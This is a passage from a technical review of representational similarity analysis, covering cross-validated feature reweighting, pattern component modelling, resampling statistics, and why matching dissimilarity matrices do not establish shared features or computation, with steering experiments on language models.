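The fitting should leave out whole stimuli, not individual pairs. If dog–hammer is in the test set while dog–saw and cat–hammer are in the training set, the noise in the dog and hammer patterns has already influenced the weights. If the weights are also meant to hold for new people, the test distances must come from people whose data were not used in the fitting.

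The method needs at least six stimuli, because each test group must have at least three to give several distances to correlate. Schütt and colleagues use two groups for small sets and up to five for 40 or more stimuli, though they describe these numbers as ad hoc. The result also depends on which stimuli share a group, so averaging over several random splits helps.

Holding out stimuli makes little sense for the days of the week, because the seven days are the whole population. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of finger movements that included all five fingers, which left no others to generalise to. A researcher who fits weights to the seven days should fit them on some prompts and test them on others.

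### Reweighting every unit

When the target comes from another network, each unit can have its own weight. Kaniuth and Hebart (2021), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, tested this on a large scale. After they standardise each activity pattern, the predicted similarity between stimuli x and y is proportional to

β₁x₁y₁ + β₂x₂y₂ + … + βₚxₚyₚ

where p is the number of units. Ordinary RSA with correlation as the similarity measure sets every β to the same value. Kaniuth and Hebart fit the βs with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It needs such a penalty because a layer can have hundreds of thousands of units, while 118 images give only 6,903 pairs. They allow negative weights, on the grounds that a single unit need not correspond to a distinct property and that a negative weight can offset others that are overrepresented. Results for a subset of the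 analyses were similar with non-negative weights.

One study compared seven layers from each of three image-recognition networks with fMRI data and people's similarity judgments for four sets of images. All scores came from held-out images. Reweighting raised the score in 144 of 168 comparisons and lowered it in 24. The increase was significant in 119 cases and the decrease in eight.

Reweighting also changed which network scored best. In early visual cortex, with 118 images, the layers of ResNet-50 had an average correlation of −0.01 before reweighting and 0.21 after. At the fifth of the seven layers, VGG-16 was significantly better than both other networks in seven of eight datasets before reweighting, but afterward ResNet-50 was significantly better than VGG-16 in seven of the eight.

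Nobody knows which network is closer to the brain, so these reversals don't show that reweighting led to the right choice. Kaniuth and Hebart therefore ran a simulation with a known answer. One candidate contained all the relevant features plus irrelevant ones that obscured them, and the other contained only some of the relevant features. Ordinary RSA favoured the second candidate on average, and reweighting correctly favoured the first.

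Whether reweighting is appropriate depends on the hypothesis. Kaniuth and Hebart give the example of faces rotated in three directions. If a researcher predicts that similarity depends on overall orientation, with all three directions counting equally, fitting a weight for each direction tests a different hypothesis. If the researcher doesn't know how much each direction matters, fitting is reasonable.

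Kaniuth and Hebart also reweighted the voxels of the brain data. For 92 images, this raised the correlation between higher visual cortex and people's similarity judgments from 0.21 to 0.41. However, they advise against reweighting voxels to choose between hypotheses, because the weights could then favor whichever voxels best fit each hypothesis. For example, a simple target for faces might score higher because it fits a small face-selective cluster, while a target for all objects has to fit the whole region.

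The same objection applies to a network's units. If the researcher reweights the units separately for each target, a line and a circle may both fit well in different parts of the same layer. Reweighting helps test whether a layer contains either shape, as Tiblias and colleagues did with projections, but it doesn't show which shape dominates the layer's geometry. To compare hypotheses about the whole layer, a researcher should give the targets free weights and leave the measured distances unchanged.

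### Pattern component modelling

RSA is not the only way to test a weighted set of features. Pattern component modelling (PCM) uses the same information about geometry but replaces the correlation between RDMs with a probability. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, explain how it works. Each voxel has a profile, which lists its responses to all the stimuli. PCM treats the profiles as random draws from a multivariate normal distribution, and a hypothesis specifies which stimuli should produce similar responses. In its simplest form, the covariance between stimuli is

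θG + σ²I

where G is the covariance matrix that the hypothesis predicts, I is the identity matrix, θ is the strength of the signal and σ² is the variance of the noise. G contains the same geometric information as a matrix of squared distances, since the squared distance between stimuli i and j is proportional to gᵢᵢ + gⱼⱼ − 2gᵢⱼ. The researcher finds the θ and σ² that make the data most probable and compares these maximum probabilities across hypotheses.

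PCM does not fit a separate weight for each feature in each voxel, so it is less likely to overfit than regression. If its assumptions hold, it provides the most powerful possible test between two hypotheses. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte found that RSA can come close if it accounts for the dependence between distances, and that regression can too if it penalises large weights appropriately.

The assumptions suit fMRI data better than a trained network's activations. The activations contain no measurement noise, so σ² would describe only what the hypothesis leaves out. Because some units dominate, it is also unrealistic to treat all units as draws from one normal distribution.

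### Better fit without a better choice

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 simulations per condition to find out which method most often picks the right hypothesis (*No Universal Winner in Model Selection*). In each simulation, they generated responses from a set of 20 features and made a rival set by replacing some of those features. The replacements had the same correlations with the other features as the originals did, so the rival set still contained much of the relevant information. Each method then scored both sets against the same responses. Its accuracy was the percentage of simulations in which the generating set scored higher, with 50% expected from guessing.

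In the first simulations, each of the 200 stimuli produced a single number, such as a reaction time. In the rival set, five features were replaced. Regression predicted the response directly from the features. RSA compared correlation distances between the features with differences between the responses.

| How the features produced the response | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
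| Weighted sum of ten features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| Position on the main axis of the feature geometry | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| The same position, compressed at both ends | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |

In the first row, regression was significantly better than RSA with Spearman's correlation but not significantly better than RSA with Pearson's. In the last row, both versions of RSA were significantly better than regression. The differences in the middle row were not significant, but they grew when the task was harder. With only one replaced feature, for example, RSA with Pearson's correlation was right in 83.5% of simulations and regression in 75.8%.

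The comparison in the last two rows somewhat favors RSA, because Gao and colleagues built that geometry from correlation distances, which RSA then also used. With Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation, RSA's accuracy fell to 85.4% and 83.4%.

Features that have no effect on the response can also affect accuracy. When the response was a weighted sum, adding 40 irrelevant features to both sets lowered the accuracy of regression to 90.0% but raised that of RSA with Pearson's correlation to 98.5%. RSA probably improved because correlation distance subtracts each pattern's mean. The response depended on the sum of ten features. If features are uncorrelated, subtracting the mean removes half of the variation in that sum when there are 20 features in total, but only a sixth when there are 60. Making ten of the original irrelevant features strongly correlated with one another lowered the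 accuracy of RSA to 76.1%.

The next simulations imitated fMRI, with 121 voxels and three runs. The rival set had just one replaced feature, which made the two sets hard to tell apart. RSA used Pearson's correlation as its comparator. The table gives the accuracies for 200 stimuli at the higher of two noise levels.

| Method | Independent noise | Noise correlated between nearby voxels |
|---|---|---|
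| Regression | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| PCM | 94.7% | 98.4% |
| RSA, correlation distance | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| RSA, cross-validated Mahalanobis distance | 62.3% | 66.5% |

PCM had a clear advantage when the noise was correlated. Part of this advantage may come from an estimate of the noise correlations, which Gao and colleagues gave to PCM and the Mahalanobis distances but not to the other methods. Within RSA, the choice of distance made a difference of almost 30 percentage points, far more than the difference between RSA with correlation distance and regression. Gao and colleagues did not test the whitened comparators, which might have helped the squared distances.

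They also tested reweighting. For each voxel, they fitted weights for the 20 features on four fifths of the stimuli, predicted the responses to the rest, and compared the predicted similarities with the measured ones. With 200 stimuli and low, independent noise, the average correlation rose from 0.367 to 0.616 for the generating set and from 0.333 to 0.585 for the rival, so the gap between them shrank slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031.

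At the higher noise level, the accuracy of the choice was 75.0% with fixed weights and 72.2% with reweighting. When the noise was correlated, reweighting significantly reduced accuracy, from 72.8% to 67.6%. Gao and colleagues found no condition in which reweighting significantly improved the choice.

These results are compatible with Kaniuth and Hebart's simulation, in which irrelevant features obscured only the better candidate, so reweighting helped it more than the other. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates the same number of irrelevant features, so reweighting could improve both by about the same amount. Reweighting can therefore correct a comparison in which bad weights lower one candidate's score more than the other's, but a higher score after reweighting is not evidence that it has done so.

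Cross-validation can itself lower accuracy because it uses fewer distances. RSA with correlation distance and fixed weights was right in 91.4% of simulations when it used all 19,900 distances among 200 stimuli, but in only 75.0% when it used the 3,900 distances within five groups of 40. A researcher who compares only fixed targets should use all the distances, since there is no fitting to correct for.

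### What shuffling can test

The usual permutation test, which shuffles the stimulus labels, tests whether the target and the measured RDM are related. It also works for a fitted target if the researcher repeats the whole fitting procedure after every shuffle. Kaniuth and Hebart did this for four combinations of data. The average scores after shuffling were close to zero, between −0.0003 and 0.0017, so their cross-validation had removed the upward bias from fitting.

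Passing this test is weak evidence for a specific hypothesis, because stimuli that are physically very similar tend to be close together in almost any representation. Shuffling also can't test whether two targets fit equally well. Suppose one target scores 0.62 and another 0.58, and the researcher wants to know whether the gap of 0.04 could be due to chance. Shuffling the labels destroys the relation between the data and both targets, so it shows how much the gap varies when both true scores are zero. The researcher needs to know how much it varies when both are about 0.6. Nili and colleagues therefore used shuffling to test whether each target was related to their fMRI data, and a bootstrap to compare the targets.

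### Resampling stimuli and subjects

A bootstrap imitates repeating the experiment by drawing a new sample from the existing one, with replacement. From the dog, cat, hammer and saw, one draw might give dog, dog, hammer and saw. The researcher builds the measured RDM and both target RDMs for this set, leaves out the meaningless distance from the dog to itself, and computes the gap between the two targets' scores. The standard deviation of the gap over thousands of draws estimates its standard error. The researcher resamples stimuli rather than distances because distances that share a stimulus are not independent.

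Resampling subjects works the same way, although a t-test on their individual gaps is simpler and, in small samples, more accurate. The choice between resampling subjects and resampling stimuli depends on whether the conclusion is meant to hold for other people who saw the same stimuli or for other stimuli.

Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when a researcher ignores variation between stimuli. They constructed two targets that fitted equally well over a pool of 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set at random for each experiment. Tests that accounted only for variation between subjects should have produced a significant difference in 5% of experiments, but the false-positive rate rose with the number of subjects, reaching 60% with 40 subjects. When the tests also resampled the stimuli, the rate stayed below 5%.

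More subjects made the problem worse because one target nearly always fits a particular set of stimuli slightly better by chance. That difference is real for those stimuli, so it becomes significant with enough subjects, even though it doesn't hold for the whole pool of stimuli.

If the conclusion should cover both new subjects and new stimuli, the obvious approach is to resample both at once. But Schütt and colleagues show that this counts the measurement noise three times. Let S be the variance from resampling subjects alone, C the variance from resampling stimuli alone, and B the variance from resampling both. Apart from small adjustments for sample size, the corrected variance is

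2(S + C) − B

For example, suppose the true variances are 1 for subjects, 4 for stimuli and 2 for noise, which add up to 7. S and C each include the noise once, so S is 3 and C is 6. B includes it three times, so B is 11. The formula gives 18 − 11 = 7. In simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli.

### What counts as a replicate in a network

As with noise ceilings, the replicates for a network can be stimuli, prompts or random seeds, depending on what the claim covers. With several prompts and many stimuli, the prompts can take the place of subjects in the formula above. The error that Schütt and colleagues simulated is easy to make here because adding prompts takes little effort. Suppose one target leads another by 0.03 on 20 nouns, and the lead has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With 100 prompts the standard error is 0.005,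 so the lead looks very reliable at six standard errors. But if resampling the nouns gives a standard error of 0.04, the lead is less than one standard error and could easily disappear with 20 other nouns.

Cacioli's target with a jump at 10 beat the smooth one at every layer in all six language models. This gives at most six independent results, because each layer builds on the one before. If the two targets were equally good, all six models would favor the same one by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The true probability may be higher, because the models probably learned from much of the same text. Resampling the numbers would show whether the gap of about 0.02 between the targets depends on only a few numbers.

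### The best of many scores

A researcher who tries five targets, 32 layers and four distance measures has 640 scores to choose from. Suppose none of the targets is related to the network, and the scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would average about 0.16. Scores from neighbouring layers are similar, so this average would be lower in practice, but an ordinary permutation test of the best score would still give too small a p-value.

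The permutation test can account for the search. After each shuffle, the researcher recomputes all 640 scores and records only the highest. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this maximum is at least as high as the best real score. Using the same shuffle for all 640 combinations preserves the correlations between their scores, so the scores don't need to be independent.

Searching also inflates scores that are truly positive. If ten layers all have a true score of 0.30, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best layer will score 0.35 on average. This can bias a comparison between targets. If a researcher tries one version of the binary target and ten of the graded one, then reports the best score for each, the graded target has an advantage because its score is the highest of ten noisy estimates.

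Comparing every target with every other also multiplies the number of tests. The seven shapes that Tiblias and colleagues compared form 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average. Dividing the threshold by 21, to about 0.0024, keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The software that accompanies *Statistical inference on representational geometries* includes such corrections.

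Such corrections do not remove the bias from choosing the best layer or distance for each target. That choice is a form of fitting, so the researcher can make it inside the cross-validation, choosing the layer and distance on the training stimuli and scoring them on the test stimuli. A target with ten versions then benefits from having them only if the version that scores best on the training stimuli also scores well on the test stimuli.

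## What a matching target says about computation

A target that beats its rivals on new stimuli gives a good description of the distances in a network. Researchers usually want to conclude more than that, by an argument of this kind:

1. The target RDM matches the measured RDM.
2. Therefore the network represents the features that the researcher used to build the target.
3. Therefore the network uses those features to compute its output.

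A match between a network's representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) and a target RDM doesn't show that the network encodes the features used to build the target, because different features can produce the same distances. Even if the network does encode those features, it may never use them. A poor match doesn't show that the network doesn't use them either, because a network may depend on a feature that barely affects its RDM.

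### Different features, same distances

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, began with two artificial systems that compared points in a plane. One system based the similarity of two points on the Euclidean distance between them, and the other based it only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. They gave both systems two datasets, each with two clusters of 50 points.

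| Cluster centres | Euclidean distance | Cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.90 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.90 | 1.00 |

Both systems separate the clusters in the first dataset, so their similarity tables correlate highly. In the second dataset, the cluster centres are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. Only the first system separates them, so the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call a high score between unlike systems a mimic effect, and the score's dependence on the dataset a modulation effect.

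They then produced both effects in image-recognition networks. They trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, and others on the same photographs with a single altered pixel whose position indicated the category. For some of these networks, a search program chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the first network's distances between categories. The pixel-trained networks classified images perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so they relied on the pixel alone. Yet on images that contained the pixel, the RDMs of the networks with matching distances matched the first network's almost as well as the RDM of another normally trained network would. The scores were much lower when the program had made the pixel distances unrelated or opposite to the category distances. On images without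 the pixel, the scores were low for all the pixel-trained networks.

The next experiment replaced the first network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. This time a patch of 5 × 5 pixels indicated the category. A network that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' RDM about as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. The supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, reports no significant difference (p = 0.38).

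These two experiments show that a mimic effect is possible, but the search program made it much easier to get. Ten positions in a plane have 20 coordinates, but shifting, rotating or rescaling the whole arrangement doesn't change the correlation, so the program had 16 numbers to adjust to fit 45 distances. The pixel positions are therefore a kind of fitted target, whereas nobody fits the features of ordinary photographs to an RDM in this way.

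The last experiment avoids this objection. Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, using only the hierarchy of the categories. For example, pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things. Networks trained with five such arrangements matched the RDM of human inferior temporal cortex about as well as normally trained networks (p = 0.65). Networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. So a feature can produce a high score merely because its distances follow the category hierarchy. Many features of natural images probably have such distances, since dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture.

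A match to a written target can be misleading in the same way. A tree-shaped target based on the same hierarchy should fit the networks with hierarchically placed pixels, even though these networks can't tell a face from a tool once the pixel is removed.

### Better stimuli and the limits of the remedy

Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful for comparing written targets that express clear hypotheses, but they criticize its use in studies where the second RDM comes from another complex system. They advise researchers to test several datasets, run controlled experiments, include stimuli on which the rival hypotheses disagree, and describe a high score only as a similarity of geometry. A later workshop version, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* (2024), puts the most emphasis on manipulating images to remove confounds.

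Their results suggest that this advice would work, since removing the pixel from the test images was enough to expose the networks that relied on it. But a researcher has to suspect a feature before removing it, and photographs have a great many features. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not show whether such confounds explain any published result.

Philosophers raised a more general version of this problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland argued that two people have similar concepts of a dog if the concept occupies a similar position among their other concepts. Fodor and Lepore objected that identical geometries can have different meanings. One person might place dogs at "small" on an axis of size and "medium" on an axis of speed, while another might place them at the same point on axes of usefulness and furriness. The distances would match, but the two people would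 be thinking about different properties. Laakso and Cottrell replied to Fodor and Lepore, and the supplement describes what followed.

Whether matching distances show that two systems represent the same things depends on what a representation is. On an externalist view, a representation's content depends on its relation to things in the world, so matching distances do not establish matching content. On a holistic view, the content consists of the relations among representations, so matching distances amount to matching content. Interpretability researchers mostly need the externalist view, because they want to know whether a network responds to, say, an object's shape or the gloss of its surface. Even a holist has to explain why the match between two systems changes with the dataset.

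According to the argument from underdetermination, any set of distances is compatible with many hypotheses about features. Finite data have this limitation in every science, but RSA is more exposed to it than most methods because an RDM deliberately leaves out the features. Better stimuli can rule out particular rival hypotheses, and the practical question is whether any plausible ones remain.

Brain recordings make the problem worse. Ramirez (2026), in *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles*, argues that similar RSA results can support incompatible conclusions about the neural code, partly because they depend on assumptions about noise. He asks researchers to explicitly simulate how a hypothesised code would produce the recorded data. *Challenges for using Representational Similarity Analysis to Infer Cognitive Processes* compares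 three simple simulations of reading. At fMRI's time resolution, similarity corresponded straightforwardly to a level of processing only in the simulation whose separate stages ran strictly in one direction. Direct access to a network's activations removes these measurement problems, but not the confounds in the stimuli.

### Features that an RDM under-reports

A network can also rely on a feature that contributes very little to the distances between its representations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether four other entries had an odd sum. The two features were statistically independent, and the networks reported both perfectly on new inputs.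 Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only around 5%, according to a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

An RDM exaggerates this difference. Suppose that each feature has its own perpendicular axis and divides the stimuli evenly. The variance along an axis is then a quarter of the squared step between the feature's two values, so ten times the variance means ten times the squared step. Leaving out all other variation, the squared distance between two stimuli is

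d² = 10 × (1 if they differ on the easy feature) + 1 × (1 if they differ on the hard feature)

With many stimuli, these distances have a correlation of 10/√101, or 0.995, with a binary target for the easy feature and 1/√101, or 0.10, with a binary target for the hard one. The easy feature therefore explains 99% of the variance in the RDM and the hard feature 1%. Because the variance of the squared distances depends on the fourth power of the step, a tenfold difference in the variance of the activations becomes a hundredfold difference in the RDM.

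With a balanced set of 92 stimuli, a permutation test would probably still detect the hard feature. But the researcher would have to think of testing for it, and a score of 0.995 for the easy feature gives little reason to look further. Standardising the units helps when one unit dominates the distances, but it would probably help little here because most units respond mainly to the easy feature. A weighted target could recover the hard feature, but only if the researcher includes that feature in the target.

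Lampinen and colleagues traced the difference to two main causes. The networks learned the easy feature first, and training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. There are also more ways to compute a hard feature, and these can spread its variance over different intermediate results. Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than features present in 50%. Part of this is due to frequency alone, since if both features shift the representation by the same amount, the rarer one has only 36% of the variance (0.09/0.25).

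A researcher can't correct for the bias by assuming that harder features are always represented more weakly. When the group trained image-recognition networks to report the colour, texture and shape of single objects, colour, the easiest feature, accounted for the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks. Shape accounted for the most in networks with residual connections, which let information skip layers, although they too learned colour faster.

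The bias also distorts comparisons between networks. In *Representation biases*, networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. A noise ceiling computed from the hard-task networks would therefore be too low, and a network trained only on the easier tasks could score above it without being able to do any of the hard ones.

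To check that the networks used both features, Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between activations with and without each feature. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input. Only extremely large changes affected its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one, so its low variance did not mean that it mattered less to the output.

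*Representation biases* also gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. The intermediate results need not resemble the quantities involved in any simple way, so a system can compute with features that no ordinary analysis of its representations would find. The example is weak evidence about trained networks, since there is no reason to expect training to hide their calculations, and such encryption is too slow for many practical uses.

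### The same function with different RDMs

Two networks with different RDMs can still compute the same function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows why, using a two-layer linear network with hidden activations h = W₁x and output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. But the hidden activations become Qh, and the distances between them can change greatly.

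For example, suppose that each feature has its own hidden unit in the earlier network, where the step from animal to tool is three times as long as the step from small to large. Multiplying the size unit's incoming weights by nine and dividing its outgoing weights by nine leaves the outputs the same but makes the size step three times as long as the category step. With ten pictures of each combination, the correlation between the category target and the squared distances falls from 0.99 to 0.08. The same change also preserves the outputs of networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

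The theorems of Braun and colleagues cover two-layer linear networks that have reached the lowest possible squared error and whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller. Such networks can have almost any hidden geometry. In one example, the hidden patterns of the items form the outline of an elephant. Two constraints each lead to a unique RDM that depends only on the training data:

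- The squared weights of both layers have the smallest possible sum.
- The squared hidden activations and the squared output weights have the smallest possible sum.

RSA reflects functional similarity reliably only when such a constraint applies. The two constraints generally produce different RDMs, so two networks that compute the same function can score below 1 if each satisfies a different constraint.

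Good performance on new data and robustness to input noise do not require either constraint, but robustness to weight noise requires the second. This may help explain why separately trained networks often have similar RDMs, if their training favours small or robust weights.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. After ordinary training from small weights, its RDM reflected the digit classes. They then used optimisation to rearrange the hidden patterns of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce that arrangement. Correct outputs alone therefore don't determine the RDM, so a researcher needs some other reason to expect networks with the same function to have the same RDM.

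### Symmetry can turn a ring into a tetrahedron

Braun and colleagues allow very broad changes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that a much more restricted change can also alter an RDM. In their simplest example, four units respond to directions on a circle. Each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions are 90° apart, and the whole set can be rotated by an offset φ.

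For four stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the squared distance is 2 − 2 sin φ cos φ between neighbouring stimuli and always 2 between opposite stimuli.

| Offset φ | Neighbouring stimuli | Opposite stimuli | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 | Tetrahedron |
| 15° | 1.5 | 2 | Between the two |
| 45° | 1 | 2 | Square |

For four items, the equidistant target is a tetrahedron and the circular target is a square. The offset determines which of these two hypotheses appears to be right, even though a linear readout can recover the stimulus direction perfectly at any offset.

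Using more stimuli reduces this problem but does not remove it. With eight evenly spaced stimuli, the same code's squared distances have a Pearson correlation with the circle of steps of 0.84 if the units' preferred directions coincide with stimuli, and 0.94 if they lie halfway between stimuli.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a general version of this result, assuming that the symmetry leaves the distribution of stimuli unchanged, that the task and its measure of error respect the symmetry, and that the readout can change along with the code. Applying the symmetry to the code then preserves performance, but it preserves the full similarity matrix only if the old and new patterns differ by a rotation or reflection in activation space.

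The days of the week satisfy these assumptions only partly. Counting forward works the same way from any day, but the answer to a question about weekends depends on whether the day is Saturday or Sunday. When a task breaks the symmetry like this, the offset can affect performance, and a difference between RDMs may reflect a difference in function.

### The same RDM with differently organised units

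Different unit responses can also produce the same RDM, because an RDM does not record how each unit responded. If two stimuli produce the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), each stimulus activates a different unit. Rotating the patterns by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both units now respond to both stimuli. The distance between the two patterns is 1.41 before and after the rotation.

In the ICML workshop paper *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences can affect behaviour. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In some networks, an extra training objective pushed units that preferred the same digit towards the same response pattern, which created groups of specialists. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The table gives averages over 20 random seeds, and the first three rows show similarity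 to ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of unit organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The measure in the third row compares the shapes of clouds of points, where each point is a unit and its position depends on the unit's responses to the stimuli. It fell by almost half, while RSA and CKA did not change significantly.

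RSA was bound to miss at least some of this difference. The lower accuracy on blurred images is more informative, because it shows that networks with nearly the same RDM can behave differently on other inputs. But the accuracy gap is small, and an RDM computed from blurred images might have revealed it. The extra objective was also designed to create specialists, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such hidden differences. Bertram and colleagues conclude that RSA remains informative about what someone can read out of a population of units, but not about how the population is organised.

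### What an RDM can establish

What someone can read out is still worth knowing. If two codes have identical Euclidean RDMs, their patterns differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection. Suppose that a linear readout with weights w recovers some property from the patterns x. If a rotation O turns each pattern into Ox, the weights Ow give the same result, because

(Ow) · (Ox) = w · x

The new weights also have the same length as the old ones, so independent noise of equal strength in every unit affects both readouts equally. If a linear readout can recover a property of the tested stimuli from one code, it can recover that property just as well from the other. This is guaranteed only when the RDMs are identical, but RDMs with a correlation of 0.9 may still differ in a way that matters.

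From this point of view, some of the functionally equivalent codes above do differ in a meaningful way. The tetrahedron and the square are equally good for recovering direction, but only the tetrahedron lets a later layer separate the stimuli at 0° and 180° from those at 90° and 270° in one linear step. The square does not allow this because the two pairs have the same midpoint. Rescaling the size unit likewise makes size easier to read if noise of a fixed strength affects every hidden unit.

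A researcher can also learn more from a mismatch than from a match. Many features can produce the distances that a circular target predicts, so a high score does not show which of them the layer uses. But if a layer places Sunday next to Monday, it does not represent the week as a straight line from Monday to Sunday, whatever features are responsible. A distance of zero is the most decisive case, because if two inputs produce identical activations at a stage that all later computation passes through, the network must give both the same output.

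A low score refutes only the claim that the network's representation has the target geometry. In the worked example, the target for the hard feature scored 0.10, although the networks depended on that feature for half of their task. To find out whether a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Moving activations along the predicted shape

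*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for experiments in which a researcher edits an internal representation and lets the network continue running. The network itself then acts as the decoder, and any effect on the output shows that the edited representation matters for the task. The researcher doesn't first have to work out which parts of the network produce or read the representation.

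Two studies illustrate the risk of leaving out this step. *Representation Without Control* (2026) examined whether the language model Gemma distinguishes realized gains and losses from those that exist only on paper. A linear readout could recover the distinction, even from new kinds of prompts, but changing activations along the corresponding direction did not reliably affect the model's choices about risk. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a signal shared across language models that predicted whether their answers were correct. Removing it changed only 1.5% of the answers. The signal was weak to begin with, predicting correctness 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

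An intervention can also test a particular shape. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities. The curves were closed loops for days and months, and open for letters and ages.

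They then compared distances between answers in the activations with distances along the output curve, using Pearson's correlation.

| Task | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

An ordinary RDM uses straight-line distances, so it would miss much of this agreement, especially for ages. But the correlations along the curve are less impressive than they look, because two curves that pass through the same answers in the same order, with similar spacing, will have similar distances along them whatever their shapes.

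The interventions provide stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the effect over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between answers that are not neighbours, an effect they call "teleportation". Sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the possible answers.

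The straight-line result also helps to distinguish between a circular and an equidistant target. Suppose that later layers score each day by the inner product of the current activation with that day's average pattern, measured from the centre of the seven averages. If the days formed a flat circle, a straight path from Tuesday to Friday would still pass through the days in order. Wednesday would score highest from 36% of the way along, Thursday from halfway, and Friday from 64%. If the days were equidistant, Tuesday would score highest until halfway and Friday after that. The observed jumps therefore count against a flat circle with this simple readout. They fit better with an arrangement closer to equidistant, such as a ring that bends through several extra dimensions. This is only a rough test because the actual readout is more complicated, but it shows how an intervention can distinguish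 between two targets that predict different outputs.

The smooth changes along the curve are partly built in, because the curve passes through the average pattern for each answer, and the pattern for Wednesday would be expected to make "Wednesday" likely. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also worked in the other direction, searching for activations that would move the outputs along the output curve. The path they found followed the bends of the activation curve.

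*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model's predictions of numbers. Moving the activations in a straight line to shift a bell-shaped prediction from a centre of 300 towards 700 made the prediction much too wide by the time its centre reached 500. It kept roughly the right width when the activations moved along the curved path through the natural activations.

Such experiments test a geometry only at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Layer 28 is near the end of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, so the results show how the network represents an answer but give little evidence of how it calculates one. Feucht and colleagues found that the same network added months at layer 18 without a reliable calendar circle there. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found decodable geometry in every layer it examined, but could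 steer predictions with it only in later layers.

*Representation biases* points out a further limitation of interventions. Researchers usually use methods that favour high-variance features to choose what to change, so they may never test a weak feature that the network also needs. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other features that would normally affect the output, making one mechanism look like the only one. Starting with small changes therefore helps, as does checking the outputs that should stay the same, which Lampinen and colleagues did when they flipped one answer and left the other unchanged.
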